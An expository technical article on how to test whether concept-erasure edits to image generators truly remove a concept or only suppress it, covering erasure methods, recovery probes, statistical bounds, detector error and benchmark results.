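# Testing whether an image generator has forgotten a concept or only stopped showing it

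## What it would mean for an image generator to forget a concept

Concept erasure is any edit to a trained image generator meant to stop it producing a chosen concept, such as an object class, an art style, a person's likeness or a facial attribute like a fringe or glasses. Developers want it for copyright, privacy and safety reasons, and because editing a large model costs far less than retraining it without the offending images. A text-to-image model edited to forget churches might respond to the prompt "a picture of a church" by drawing a barn or an empty field. That output doesn't show whether the model retains nothing about churches or could still draw one perfectly well if the request were made in another way.

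Suppression is the usual word for when a concept no longer appears under ordinary use but the model can still produce it some other way. Removal is a stronger claim, that the model is no better at producing the concept than a comparable model that never learned it. To tell them apart, researchers use probes. In each probe, they change one thing about how they run the edited model and check whether the concept returns. They check with a detector, usually a separate image classifier. The recovery rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of test images in which the detector finds the concept.

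In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues made ten edited models, each meant to forget one object class, and generated 500 images per class from each. Among images that should have shown a French horn, the edit reduced the share in which a classifier recognised one from 99.6% to 0.4%. For churches, the share fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. In some of the pictures, the edit removed the crosses but left the building. Whether that model has half forgotten churches or wholly forgotten one part of them depends on what counts as a church, and the same difficulty arises at every later stage.

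### From random numbers to a picture

A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator that turns a latent code, a vector of numbers usually drawn from a normal distribution, into an image in a single pass. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator's weights change until the second network can no longer do so reliably. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also learns to turn codes into images. Its encoder compresses each training image to a code, its decoder rebuilds the image from that code, and a penalty keeps the codes close to a normal distribution so that a new random code also decodes to a plausible image. In both kinds of model, nearby codes give similar images, and a small change to the code in the right direction can add glasses to a face. The basic versions take no text input. To make one forget glasses, an edit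 has to change what the model generates from every code that used to produce a face with glasses.

A diffusion model begins with random noise, called the starting noise, and turns it into an image over several dozen steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the sampler subtracts part of that prediction. Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most erasure research, does this in the compressed latent space of a VAE. It has three parts: a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors; a U-Net, which predicts the noise; and the VAE's decoder, which turns the finished latent into pixels. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) still describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the field's standard base model, so most of the evidence about erasure concerns a fairly old generator. Work on newer designs has begun. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), for example, is about flow-matching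 models, which learn a path from noise to image differently.

Text enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, where each region of the half-formed picture computes a query and each word vector supplies a key and a value. The region takes in the values of the words whose keys best match its query. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, made with and without the word "car" in the prompt. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word. The self-attention layers, through which regions of the picture exchange information, contributed to the car's features in both. So some of what the network has learned about cars is in the cross-attention layers, and some is elsewhere and works even when the prompt doesn't mention a car.

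### Guidance, and how to reverse it

At every step the sampler runs the U-Net twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt. Write ε(z, c) and ε(z) for the two noise predictions on the current latent z. Guidance combines them:

ε̂ = ε(z) + α (ε(z, c) − ε(z)), with α greater than 1.

The difference in brackets is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture, and α exaggerates the pull. A typical setting is 7.5.

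Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, trains the model to do the reverse. They keep a frozen copy of the original and fine-tune a second copy, whose predictions carry a prime here, towards this target:

ε′(z, c) ← ε(z) − η (ε(z, c) − ε(z)).

Here c is the name of the concept to erase and η sets the strength. Only the sign in front of the bracket has changed. Training needs no photographs of churches, because the frozen model supplies the direction "towards church" and the new copy learns to go the other way. If the prediction for the empty prompt stays as it was, putting the edited prediction into the guidance formula gives

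ε̂′ = ε(z) − αη (ε(z, c) − ε(z)),

so that the sampler, with α at 7.5 and η at 1, now pushes away from churches exactly as hard as the original's extra term pushed towards them.

What such an edit leaves behind is easier to see in probabilities. By Bayes' rule, for an image x and a concept c,

log p(x|c) = log p(x) + log p(c|x) + constant.

The term p(x) is the probability that the model generates image x without a prompt. The term p(c|x) behaves like a classifier inside the generator, measuring how well the word c fits the image. Noise predictions correspond, up to a scale factor, to gradients of log probabilities, so the bracketed term in the guidance formula corresponds to the gradient of log p(c|x), and ε(z) to the gradient of log p(x). ESD's target reverses the sign of the classifier term but does not require p(x) to change.

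An idealised calculation shows the rough size of the effect. Suppose one unprompted image in a thousand shows a church, and the hidden classifier gives churches a score of 1 and everything else 0.0001. Given the word "church" and no extra guidance, the original model draws a church about ten times in eleven. ESD's target with η = 1 divides each image's unprompted probability by its classifier score, so the same word yields a church about once in ten million. With an empty prompt, the edited model still draws one church in a thousand, so typing "church" makes a church less likely than typing nothing. If a model had never learned the word, typing it would have no effect, and churches would appear at their ordinary rate. To stay below that rate, the edited network must still encode something about which images show churches. Real edits end up far from this target, as the 54.2% shows, but it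 is what training aims for.

One network makes both the prompted and unprompted predictions, so a change to its weights can alter both. Most of the change, though, is in the prompted prediction. *Set You Straight* (2025) finds that fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how they alter the conditional score, which is another name for the prompted prediction.

### The erasure methods that recur

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts named explicitly in the prompt, such as an artist's style. ESD-u fine-tunes the other layers of the U-Net and has a broader effect. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed traces of that style from images in the styles of other artists.

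Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses no gradual training. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes it as solving a single least-squares problem for the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention. The edit is meant to make the erased word behave like some other word while a list of protected words keeps its effect. RECE begins with the same kind of edit, then computes a text embedding that would still call up the concept, edits that away too, and repeats. MACE (mass concept erasure) combines a closed-form edit of cross-attention with small trainable add-on matrices, and its developers designed it to erase up to a hundred concepts at once.

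Gradient ascent increases the ordinary training loss on images of the concept, which makes the model worse at generating them. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to be better at generating the concept, records how the weights changed, and shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. Both methods affect the model's ability to denoise images of the concept, not just how it responds to the prompt.

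AdvUnlearn and STEREO are later methods that build an attack into the defence. AdvUnlearn starts from ESD's objective, trains against adversarial prompts and adds a penalty for changing the concepts that should stay. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn resists attacks best when it edits the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged. STEREO first searches for prompts that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the model against them.

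### Avoidance and removal

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ESD removes the concept from the model's parameters, which would make the weights safe to release. Two of them, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, later co-wrote *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), which proposes two conceptual models of what an edit may do. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the process that steers generation towards the concept, and the concept itself may survive. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers the concept's unconditional likelihood and leaves the steering intact. In terms of the identity above, avoidance changes log p(c|x) and destruction changes log p(x).

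Destroying a concept and avoiding it should differ in what the model draws instead of a church. If the concept is destroyed, guidance still steers the sampler toward a region where the model no longer makes good images, so the sampler should settle on the nearest plausible image, and on much the same one each time. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, in the earlier *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, call these substitutes memory sinks. If the model only avoids the concept, guidance steers the sampler toward nothing in particular, so the replacements should vary about as much as unprompted images do. Gradient ascent and task vectors mostly fit destruction, while ESD-x and ESD-u mostly fit avoidance. The probes roughly support this division, since they recover concepts erased by ESD or UCE more readily than those erased by gradient ascent. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing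 methods rely on avoidance.

Lu and colleagues rightly treat the division as a working hypothesis without sharp boundaries. In their preprint, task vectors and STEREO both hold up well against optimised prompts but behave differently when the model is given part of an image. Destroying a concept can also damage unrelated ones. After gradient ascent, a classifier recognised only 52.2% of unrelated concepts in the model's pictures, against 75.0% after UCE, so a low recovery rate for churches may partly reflect a model that has become worse at drawing in general.

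The term "destruction-based removal" describes how an edit works, and such an edit can fall short of removal in the strict sense. It can lower the probability of churches a hundredfold and still leave a model that draws them better than one that never learned them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) instead defines removal as taking specific items out of the training data and retraining, or provably approximating that. It classes nearly everything developers do to a finished generative model as output suppression. By that definition, every method in the previous section is suppression, including gradient ascent.

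### Three standards of forgetting

The least demanding standard is that the concept no longer appears under ordinary prompts. For example, the detector should find no churches when someone types the word "church" or an everyday sentence that contains it. The French horn figures measured this kind of absence. It matters for many products because most users will only ever type ordinary prompts, but it is weak evidence of forgetting. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model also returns a coherent picture when given a string of random letters. A coherent picture with no church in it could therefore come from a model that cannot interpret the prompt, one that steers away from it, or one that has lost the concept.

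A more demanding standard is resistance to a stated set of probes. The probes need to be stated because a low recovery rate covers only the methods somebody tried, at the effort they put in. In the work of Lu and colleagues, one edit to erase churches withstood two searches for a better prompt or text embedding but failed when they added noise during sampling. A probe can also be too powerful. A flexible decoder may turn some contrived latent code into almost any picture, including pictures of things it never saw in training, so a recovered image could owe more to the search than to what the model remembers. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) therefore requires starting noise that yields a good image of the erased concept and is about as likely as the noise behind normal images.

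The strictest standard is equivalence to a reference model, which is trained the same way on the same data but without the concept. (Some papers call this model the oracle, the gold standard or the retain-only model.) An edited model meets the standard if no probe, including any not yet invented, gets more churches out of it than out of the reference. Covering future probes makes this standard stricter than resistance, but it is also more lenient because it doesn't require a recovery rate of zero. If the reference draws a church one time in twenty under some probe, the edited model may do so too.

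Equivalence can also cover everything else the model does. George and colleagues use a measure called FADE, which adds up the mismatch between the edited model and the reference in both directions. For a prompt y it is

FADE = E₁ log( p_ref(x|y) / p_edit(x|y) ) + E₂ log( p_edit(x|y) / p_ref(x|y) ),

where E₁ averages over images from the reference and E₂ over images from the edited model. The first part grows when the edit has made the model unlikely to produce pictures that the reference produces freely, which is collateral damage. The second grows when the edited model produces pictures that the reference hardly ever would, such as leftover churches. FADE is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

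Their results on art styles show that a method can do well by one standard and badly by another. MACE removed the erased style from every test image made with ordinary prompts, but the model's accuracy on unrelated prompts fell to 1%. Its FADE, the average distance from the reference, was 67,370, compared with 130 for the best method. UCE's FADE was 138, close to the best, but it suppressed the erased styles in only 29% of images, compared with 88% for the best method. So a model can be close to the reference on average and still contain the concept, and it can pass the ordinary-prompt test despite severe damage to its other abilities. A claim that a model is equivalent to the reference therefore needs a comparison on the erased concept as well as the average distance.

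### Why the reference model is usually missing

The obvious obstacle is the amount of computing required. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data from which it had filtered explicit images, and Gandikota and colleagues put the training at 150,000 GPU-hours on a collection of five billion images. A proper test of church erasure would need a similar run with churches filtered out, and a test of French horn erasure would need another. Ideally, each run would be repeated, since two training runs on the same data do not produce identical models.

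Version 2.0 also shows that training on filtered data may not reveal how a model without the concept would behave. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 as containing nudity and still flagged 417 from version 2.0. Either the filter missed some nude images or the model could generate nudity without having been shown it directly, and the count doesn't show which. Version 2.0 also used a different text encoder, so it would have been a poor reference for version 1.4 even with a perfect filter.

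Somebody then has to decide which images to leave out. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. If a developer removes only the copyrighted pictures it can find, photographs of people in Halloween costumes remain. If it removes everything related, including comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, the model will lack much more than Spiderman. Removing churches raises the same problem with wedding photographs and skylines that have a steeple in them. Two teams could each train a reference model in good faith, draw the boundary in different places, and disagree about whether the same edit had succeeded.

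Even with a sensible boundary, the reference model may still draw the concept. Generative models are useful because they combine what they have learned, and Bogen and colleagues stress that a model retrained without any protected picture of Spiderman might still produce something close to him. A church is easier to produce because its parts appear in pictures of other things. Town halls have towers, graveyards have crosses, and museums have tall arched windows. If a prompt lists these parts, a network trained without any pictures of churches may draw a recognisable one, and the detector will count it as a recovery.

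Image generators can also learn a style from a few examples, which makes forgetting harder to test. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes one of the few reference models for art, a text-to-image model trained only on photographs, with paintings kept out. From a handful of an artist's works, it learned to imitate the style about as well as models trained on huge collections of art, according to user studies and automatic measures. A probe that gives an edited model examples of a forgotten style may therefore be teaching it the style again.

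A recovery rate therefore means little without a comparison. If a probe produces churches in 40% of images from the edited model and 2% from the reference model, the edited model still retains some knowledge of churches. If the reference model's rate is 38%, the result mostly reflects the probe's own ability to produce churches. Where no reference model exists, testers can instead run a negative control. They apply the same probe where no knowledge of the concept can be found, for example to a smaller model that never learned it, and count how many churches still appear.

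## What can be learned from generated images alone

Most evaluations of concept erasure use only generated images. The tester prompts the edited model with the concept's name, generates a few hundred images and runs a detector on them. Many papers also report a score from CLIP, a pair of networks that produce similar vectors for an image and a text that describes it. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. The tester then prompts the model for concepts that the edit should not have affected, to check for general damage.

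Lu and colleagues ran this test on ten object classes and three art styles. Concepts that should have survived the edits had average CLIP scores between 28.8 and 31.2, and erased ones between 20.9 and 24.3, so by this measure all five methods worked. But CLIP and a classifier can rank the methods in opposite orders. Gradient ascent had the highest CLIP score on erased concepts, 24.3 against 22.4 for UCE, which suggests that it erases less effectively. In the later conference version, however, a classifier recognised the erased object in only 0.6% of images after gradient ascent and in 4.4% after UCE. This is probably because gradient ascent often replaces the concept with something similar. If a model draws another breed of dog in place of an English springer spaniel, the dog still raises the CLIP score, even though the classifier detects no spaniel. Lu and colleagues warn that CLIP scores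 may not fully capture how thoroughly an edit has erased a concept.

### A barn in place of a church

A diffusion model draws a coherent picture even for a string of random letters, because the sampler moves toward a plausible image whatever vectors the text encoder supplies. So if the edited model responds to "church" with a well-drawn barn, the barn alone gives no reason to think that the model has forgotten the concept of a church.

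Prompts of random letters are a useful control. If the edited model draws fewer churches for "church" than for random letters, the word still has an effect, which it wouldn't have in a model that had never learned it. But both rates may be very low, and low rates take many images to measure.

### Zero churches in 500 images

Suppose a tester generates n independent images and finds no church. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

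(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical treatments, recommends it for samples above 30. The guide warns that finding no cases of a side effect does not show that a drug never causes it, and tells reviewers to ask how many patients the investigators followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects.

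If none of 500 images shows a church, the upper bound on the rate is 0.6%, so a service that receives a million similar requests could still return up to 6,000 churches. Smaller samples give much looser bounds, 9.5% for 30 clean images and 53% for four. In the idealised example earlier, the model drew one church in a thousand images without any prompt. A tester would need more than 3,000 images without a single church to show that typing "church" pushes the rate below that.

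The bound also assumes that the images are drawn independently from the kind of use that matters. Testers often break this assumption by generating many images from few prompts. Suppose one prompt in twenty reliably produces churches and the others never do, for an average rate of 5%. A tester who picks ten prompts at random and makes 50 images from each has a 60% chance of picking none of the prompts that produce churches (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). The tester would then report no churches in 500 images and a bound of 0.6%, although the true rate is 5%.

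A test can also miss a concept because the sampler normally draws its starting noise at random. If only one noise vector in a billion produces a church, a church will almost certainly not turn up in the sample, though somebody who searches for that vector may still find it. A sample without churches therefore supports only the claim that people who use similar prompts, random noise and the same settings will rarely see one. The same limit applies to GANs and VAEs when testers count how often a feature such as glasses appears in images generated from random latent codes.

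### When the detector is wrong

The bound treats every detector verdict as correct. Let m be the miss rate, the share of real churches that the detector overlooks, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of other pictures in which it reports a church. If the true rate is p, the observed rate q is

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

A detector's errors can hide a concept that a model still draws occasionally. Suppose an edited model draws a church in 1% of its images, and the detector misses 50% of churches and wrongly flags 2% of other images. Among 500 images, about five will contain churches. The detector will catch two or three of these and wrongly flag about ten other images, for an expected total of 12.4 flags. A model that never draws churches would average 10 flags, give or take about three by chance. To detect this difference four times out of five with a standard 5% significance test, the tester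 would need more than 5,500 images, even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the formula and notes that it fails when the test is as likely to be positive in people without the disease as in people with it, which here means m + f = 1. The formula can also give impossible answers in small samples. With the detector above, 8 flags in 500 images give an estimated rate of −0.8%. If the detector never raises false alarms but misses half the churches, zero flags in 500 images put the upper bound on the rate at 1.2%, compared with 0.6% if it misses none.

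The correction needs error rates measured on images from edited models, because a detector that works well on ordinary pictures may do worse on odd or half-erased ones. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested this in *EMMA*, a benchmark for concept erasure. They took models edited to forget a bicycle, a backpack, a cat or a fire hydrant, labelled the objects in 50 images per concept and method by hand, and compared their labels with each detector's. They measured agreement as the number of labels on both lists divided by the number on either. For the best of three detectors, agreement fell from 0.97 on the unedited model to between 0.65 and 0.70 on edited ones. For CLIP used as a detector, it fell from 0.97 to about 0.5.

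The overlap drops both when the detector misses an object and when it reports one that isn't there, so those figures are not miss rates. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the unedited images came only from prompts that named the object, while the edited models also received indirect descriptions. Still, a drop this large makes it unsafe to assume that a detector's published accuracy holds here. Some detectors also respond to a texture when the object is absent.

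### Describing the concept without naming it

EMMA addresses the problem of sampling too few prompts by using a wider range of them. It covers 206 concepts, including 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities and 40 art styles, and uses 30 images per prompt. Besides the plain name, its prompts include synonyms and descriptions that avoid the name, all written by ChatGPT. The description of a dog, for instance, mentions a loyal companion that wags its tail and is eager for a walk. To check that the descriptions were clear, Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to match 94 of them to one of five concepts. They chose correctly 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones.

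The benchmark scores a method by the share of images without the erased concept. The table instead gives the share in which the detector found the erased object, averaged over the 79 objects.

| Model | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
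| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% |

When the prompt names the object, MACE seems to erase it almost perfectly. When a long description replaces the name, MACE draws the object 38% as often as the unedited model does, and ESD draws it half as often as the unedited model. UCE performs worst of the three with names but best with long descriptions, so the ranking of the methods depends on the choice of prompts.

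An edited model's results need to be compared with the unedited model's because descriptions sometimes fail even when nothing has been erased. Given a long description of a celebrity, the unedited model produced a recognisable likeness in only 7.5% of images, so an edited model could score above 90% for erasure on this test without having forgotten anything. The same problem occurs with objects. After editing with Forget-Me-Not, a method that trains the model to ignore the erased word, the object appeared in 94.2% of images when the prompt named it and in 78.8% when the prompt gave a long description. The unedited base model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, gave 92.7% and 78.4%, so the edit had almost no effect, and the lower figure for long descriptions is not evidence of better erasure.

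For art styles, MACE's score of 93.1% on long descriptions is high mainly because the detector rarely found the style in the unedited model's images either. The score means that the detector found the style in 6.9% of the edited model's images, compared with 10.9% of the unedited model's. The edited model therefore still produced the style nearly two-thirds as often, though this ratio is rough because false alarms could make up a good part of both figures at such low rates.

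EMMA has no reference model for comparison, so some of MACE's 29.5% could come from descriptions that list an object's visible parts, which a model might assemble without knowing the object. Still, the increase from 1.4% shows that the name test greatly understated how often ordinary language can produce the object.

The benchmark also tests whether the model can still draw objects similar to the erased one. After a MACE edit, the model drew similar objects correctly in 79.4% of images, compared with 91.6% for randomly chosen other objects. The unedited model scored about 94% on both. After several of the edits that erased apples, requests for an orange produced orange-coloured pictures without the features of the fruit. The larger drop for similar objects suggests that the edits affect something similar concepts share, rather than only reducing general drawing ability, but it doesn't show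 whether the model has forgotten apples themselves.

### Subclasses, compound prompts and leaking attributes

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, varied the prompts more systematically. They combined each of 79 objects with optional sizes, colours and materials, from "car" to "small red wooden car". This gave 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. Each model generated four images per prompt, far too few to say much about any one prompt, but the averages are based on 20,224 images per model. The study tested ESD, UCE, RECE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and SPM, which adds small adapters to the network.

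Across the erased objects and their compound forms, CLIP still found the object in 23% to 34% of images, compared with 93% before editing. The rate rose as the prompt moved further from the erased word. In one example, every method stopped the model from drawing "a bird" but left it able to draw "a red bird". Three other detectors, which answer yes-or-no questions about an image, gave averages within about three percentage points of CLIP's, so the results are less likely to reflect an error peculiar to one detector. All four could still make the same errors on edited images.

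Erasing a broad category had even less effect. After edits aimed at "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles such as cars and bicycles still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. In seven of the eleven categories, the figure stayed above 80% for every method. Detector error could not plausibly explain such high rates, so the models can clearly still draw vehicles. How serious a failure this is depends on what the developer meant to erase. There is no direct reason for an edit aimed at the word "vehicle" to affect the word "car", and a developer who wants to erase cars can name them. But listing names may not be enough. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 compound forms of "couch" at once, the edited models still drew couches, though erasing the forms one at a time worked better.

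Their study also found that erasing an object makes its attributes more likely to appear on another object in the prompt. They tested prompts such as "a wooden bench and a bird", in which the erased object has an attribute and the second object does not. CLIP detected the attribute on the second object in 35% of images before the edit and in 52% to 61% afterwards. One model's attention maps suggest how this happens. Cross-attention normally applies the word "wooden" to the region where the bench is forming. After the edit removed the bench, the attention shifted to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

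Leakage is damage that a test looking only for benches would miss, but it is weak evidence about whether the model still knows what a bench is. A model that had never learned the word might also put the wood on the bird, because there would be no bench to put it on. One could check this by replacing "bench" with a made-up noun in the prompt and running it on the unedited model. If the bird turned wooden just as often, the leak would come from the missing object and would not be evidence that the edited model still knows what a bench is.

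### Inferring the mechanism from the replacements

Concept tracing tries to get more out of the same images by asking what appears in place of the concept, and how that changes as the edit gets stronger. At each strength s, Lu and colleagues prompted the model with the erased name, generated 25 images per concept and computed a CLIP vector eᵢ(s) for each image. They then tracked two quantities:

c(s) = the mean of the eᵢ(s), with drift D(s) = ‖c(s) − c(0)‖,

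W(s) = the mean of ‖eᵢ(s) − c(s)‖.

The drift D measures how far the typical picture has moved from the original concept, and the spread W measures how much the pictures differ from one another. For the reasons given earlier, W should stay small under destruction and rise under avoidance. Tracing adds the prediction that D should keep growing with strength under destruction, but level off under avoidance once the pictures resemble those generated without a prompt.

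The curves roughly fit the expected pattern. For gradient ascent and task vectors, the drift rose almost linearly with strength. For both versions of ESD, it rose early and then levelled off. The spread stayed small under gradient ascent. When the method was used against English springer spaniels, for example, the model kept drawing much the same unusual dog. The spread grew under ESD and, to a lesser degree, under task vectors.

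To see whether such substitutes already existed in the original model, Lu and colleagues used textual inversion, which learns a new word vector from example images. For each substitute, they learned one vector in the original model and one in the edited model, then generated 100 images from each. The original model reproduced the substitutes about as consistently as the edited model did, and it reproduced the spaniel's replacement much more consistently. This fits the idea that the edit redirects the model to something it could already draw. The evidence would be stronger with a control, because textual inversion can also produce a vector for something the model has never drawn before.

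Tracing has a more basic weakness, because a model that only avoids a concept can also produce consistent substitutes. In Wei and colleagues' settings, MACE maps every erased object to "sky" and UCE maps a cat to "animal". A model that generated sky every time it was prompted with "cat" would produce a tight cluster of images even if everything it had learned about cats were intact. A small spread can therefore reflect the developer's choice of replacement.

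The shape of the drift curves is also hard to compare between methods. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 steps, but gradient ascent for only 60 on most concepts and ten on two of them, because longer gradient ascent runs can wreck the whole model. Gradient ascent might also have levelled off if the model could have withstood more training. In addition, ESD trains on the concept's name, the same prompt the tracing test uses, while gradient ascent and task vectors learn mainly from images. An early plateau for ESD may therefore partly reflect how quickly the model stops responding to that name.

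## Moving through the latent space of GANs and VAEs

A basic GAN or VAE takes no prompt, so testers who want more than random samples have to change the latent code. If a developer has edited a face generator to stop it drawing fringes, testers can look for a code that still produces one. They can move codes in a direction that added a fringe before the edit, run an optimiser, or start from a photograph of somebody with a fringe.

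### Turning an attribute into a direction

To find the direction for a fringe, a tester generates a few thousand faces, sorts them into those with a fringe and those without, and averages the latent codes in each group. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

d = (mean code with a fringe) − (mean code without), and u = d / ‖d‖.

Features equally common in both groups, such as a blue background, roughly cancel in the subtraction. Dividing the difference by its length gives a unit vector u, and the projection s = u·z measures how far a code z lies in that direction. Adding a positive multiple of u to a code should give nearly the same face with more of a fringe.

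Moon, Cho and Kim built an unlearning method on this idea in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs* (2024), and newer papers still use the method as a baseline. Moon et al. also checked how well the projection alone identifies the attribute. In ProgGAN, a GAN trained on celebrity photographs, they compared random pairs of one face with a fringe and one without. The face with the fringe had the higher projection in about 89% of pairs.

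### Redirecting codes at a threshold

Moon and colleagues began with 5,000 generated faces and used a classifier in place of a human user to sort them. They computed the direction and set a threshold t halfway between the average projections of the two groups. Then they froze the original generator f and trained a copy g on random codes, with a target that depends on the side of the threshold:

if s < t, g(z) should match f(z);

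if s ≥ t, g(z) should match f(z − (s − t)u).

The training loss compares the two images pixel by pixel. For redirected codes, it also compares the images' structure, because training on pixel differences alone tends to produce blurry faces.

In two dimensions, let u = (1, 0) and t = 1. The code (0.4, 2) is below the threshold, so its image should stay the same. For any code whose first coordinate is above 1, g should produce the image that the original generator produced with that coordinate set to 1. The codes (1.5, −0.7) and (3, −0.7) should therefore both give the original image for (1, −0.7).

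The example uses the unit vector, but the paper's formula multiplies the shift by the unnormalised d, which puts the code on the threshold only if d has length 1. If d were (2, 0), the code (3, −0.7) would move four units left to (−1, −0.7), well past the threshold.

Even perfect training would leave some fringes. The target matches the original below the threshold, including any fringes that the projection missed, and a face exactly at the threshold may still have a short fringe. But a perfectly trained g would draw nothing that the original drew only beyond the threshold. A search of the latent space therefore tests, among other things, how far the trained network falls short of its target.

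StyleGAN adds a complication because it has two parts. A mapping network turns the random vector into an intermediate code, and a synthesis network draws the face from that code. Moon and colleagues found their direction among the intermediate codes and left the mapping network unchanged, so it still produces the codes that used to yield glasses as often as before. The edit changes only what the synthesis network draws from those codes, so a tester can start with them.

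### Attribute rates in random samples

Moon and colleagues sampled 10,000 random images from each model and ran a classifier on them. The table gives the share of images in which the classifier found the attribute. VDVAE is a deep VAE.

| Model | Attribute | Original | Unlearned | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgGAN | Fringe | 6.74% | 0.42% | 0.49% |
| ProgGAN | Beard | 3.02% | 1.01% | 0.98% |
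| VDVAE | Fringe | 3.36% | 0.28% | 0.21% |
| VDVAE | Beard | 7.22% | 2.41% | 1.09% |
| StyleGAN | Glasses | 6.16% | 0.19% | none |

For fringes in ProgGAN, chance easily explains the difference between 42 images and 49. For beards in VDVAE, 241 images against 109 is a clear excess, so sampling alone was enough to find beards that the edit had left behind.

A close match with the reference is also less impressive when a developer can tune the edit. When Moon and colleagues raised the weight on the unlearning part of the loss from 1 to 5, the fringe rate fell from 5.36% to 0.01%, far below the reference's rate. The 0.42% comes from a setting in between.

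It is unclear whether the reference model ever learned the attribute. In the main text, Moon and colleagues describe training it from scratch without the images that contained the attribute, but in the appendix they describe continuing to train the original model without those images. If the appendix is correct, the reference had already learned to draw fringes, and its 0.49% shows only how rarely it draws them after more training on faces without them. It would then be the product of another unlearning method, and a poor substitute for a model that never learned the attribute. *Adapt then Unlearn* (2023), which erases fringes, hats, baldness and glasses from StyleGAN2, uses a GAN trained from scratch on the desired images as its gold standard, but it too measures forgetting by counting how often the feature appears in generated samples.

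Another weakness of sampled rates is that a filter can lower them without changing the generator. Panda and Prathosh (2023), in *FAST*, use a similar projection and threshold to discard any code that lies too far along the unwanted direction. They call this "weak unlearning" and prove that, under stated conditions, its outputs have nearly the same distribution as those of an unlearned model. Such a filter could match every number in the reference column even if the generator could still draw fringes as well as before.

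### Searching for a code that restores the fringe

Moon and colleagues also ran a latent search on a ProgGAN trained on a higher-quality set of celebrity faces. They started from 10,000 random codes and moved each one 50 small steps, always in the direction that raised a classifier's score for a fringe. The share of images with a fringe rose from 3.54% to 14.28% for the original model and from 0.96% to 5.54% for the unlearned model.

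So the edit made fringes harder to find. Still, the search raised the unlearned model's rate of producing them almost sixfold, compared with fourfold for the original. After the search, the unlearned model produced fringes more often than the original did from random codes.

A search like this can fool the classifier that guides it, because it favours any change that raises the score, and a faint pattern on the forehead may raise it as much as hair does. Moon and colleagues therefore scored the results with a second classifier, trained from a different random seed. This removes errors peculiar to the first network, but the two have the same design and may well share others. A different kind of detector, or people looking at the faces, would give a stronger check.

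The search also made the images worse. The Fréchet Inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 24.0 to 38.4 for the unlearned model and from 23.5 to 44.3 for the original. Detectors make more mistakes on odd images, so some of the 5.54% may be false alarms. Moon and colleagues show examples in which both models produce a fringe after the search, but a few examples can't establish how often this happens.

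It is also hard to say how unusual the recovered codes were, because the paper gives the limit on the change to each coordinate as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another. ProgGAN codes usually contain 512 numbers, so the first limit lets a code move a total distance of up to about 2.3, and the second up to about 22.6, which is about the length of a typical random code.

Moon and colleagues report the search only for the original and unlearned models, and the most important omission is the reference model. Hair and foreheads appear in nearly every training image, and the right code might combine them into a fringe even in a model trained without fringes. It is therefore unclear how much of the 5.54% reflects leftover knowledge.

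A tester can check the second classifier with less compute by moving the same codes equally far in random directions and counting the fringes it reports. A high count would show that damaged images trigger false detections. The search on a reference model would still be needed, because random movement does not help the generator assemble a fringe.

A failed search should be interpreted just as carefully. If this edit worked perfectly, every code beyond the threshold would give the same image as the code at the threshold, so the classifier's gradient along u would be zero there. Real training only approximates this, but an optimiser that takes 50 small steps could still stall in such a flat region even if there were a fringe further on. Longer moves and several starting points would make a failure more informative.

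### What a latent-editing test should vary

The edit trains the generator to stop responding along one direction, so a test along that direction mainly checks whether training worked. Testing other directions reveals more. A tester can find them by recomputing the difference of means from a fresh set of faces, or by training a classifier on the latent codes and following its gradient. Faces whose fringes the original projection missed are good starting points, because the generator was trained to leave those faces unchanged.

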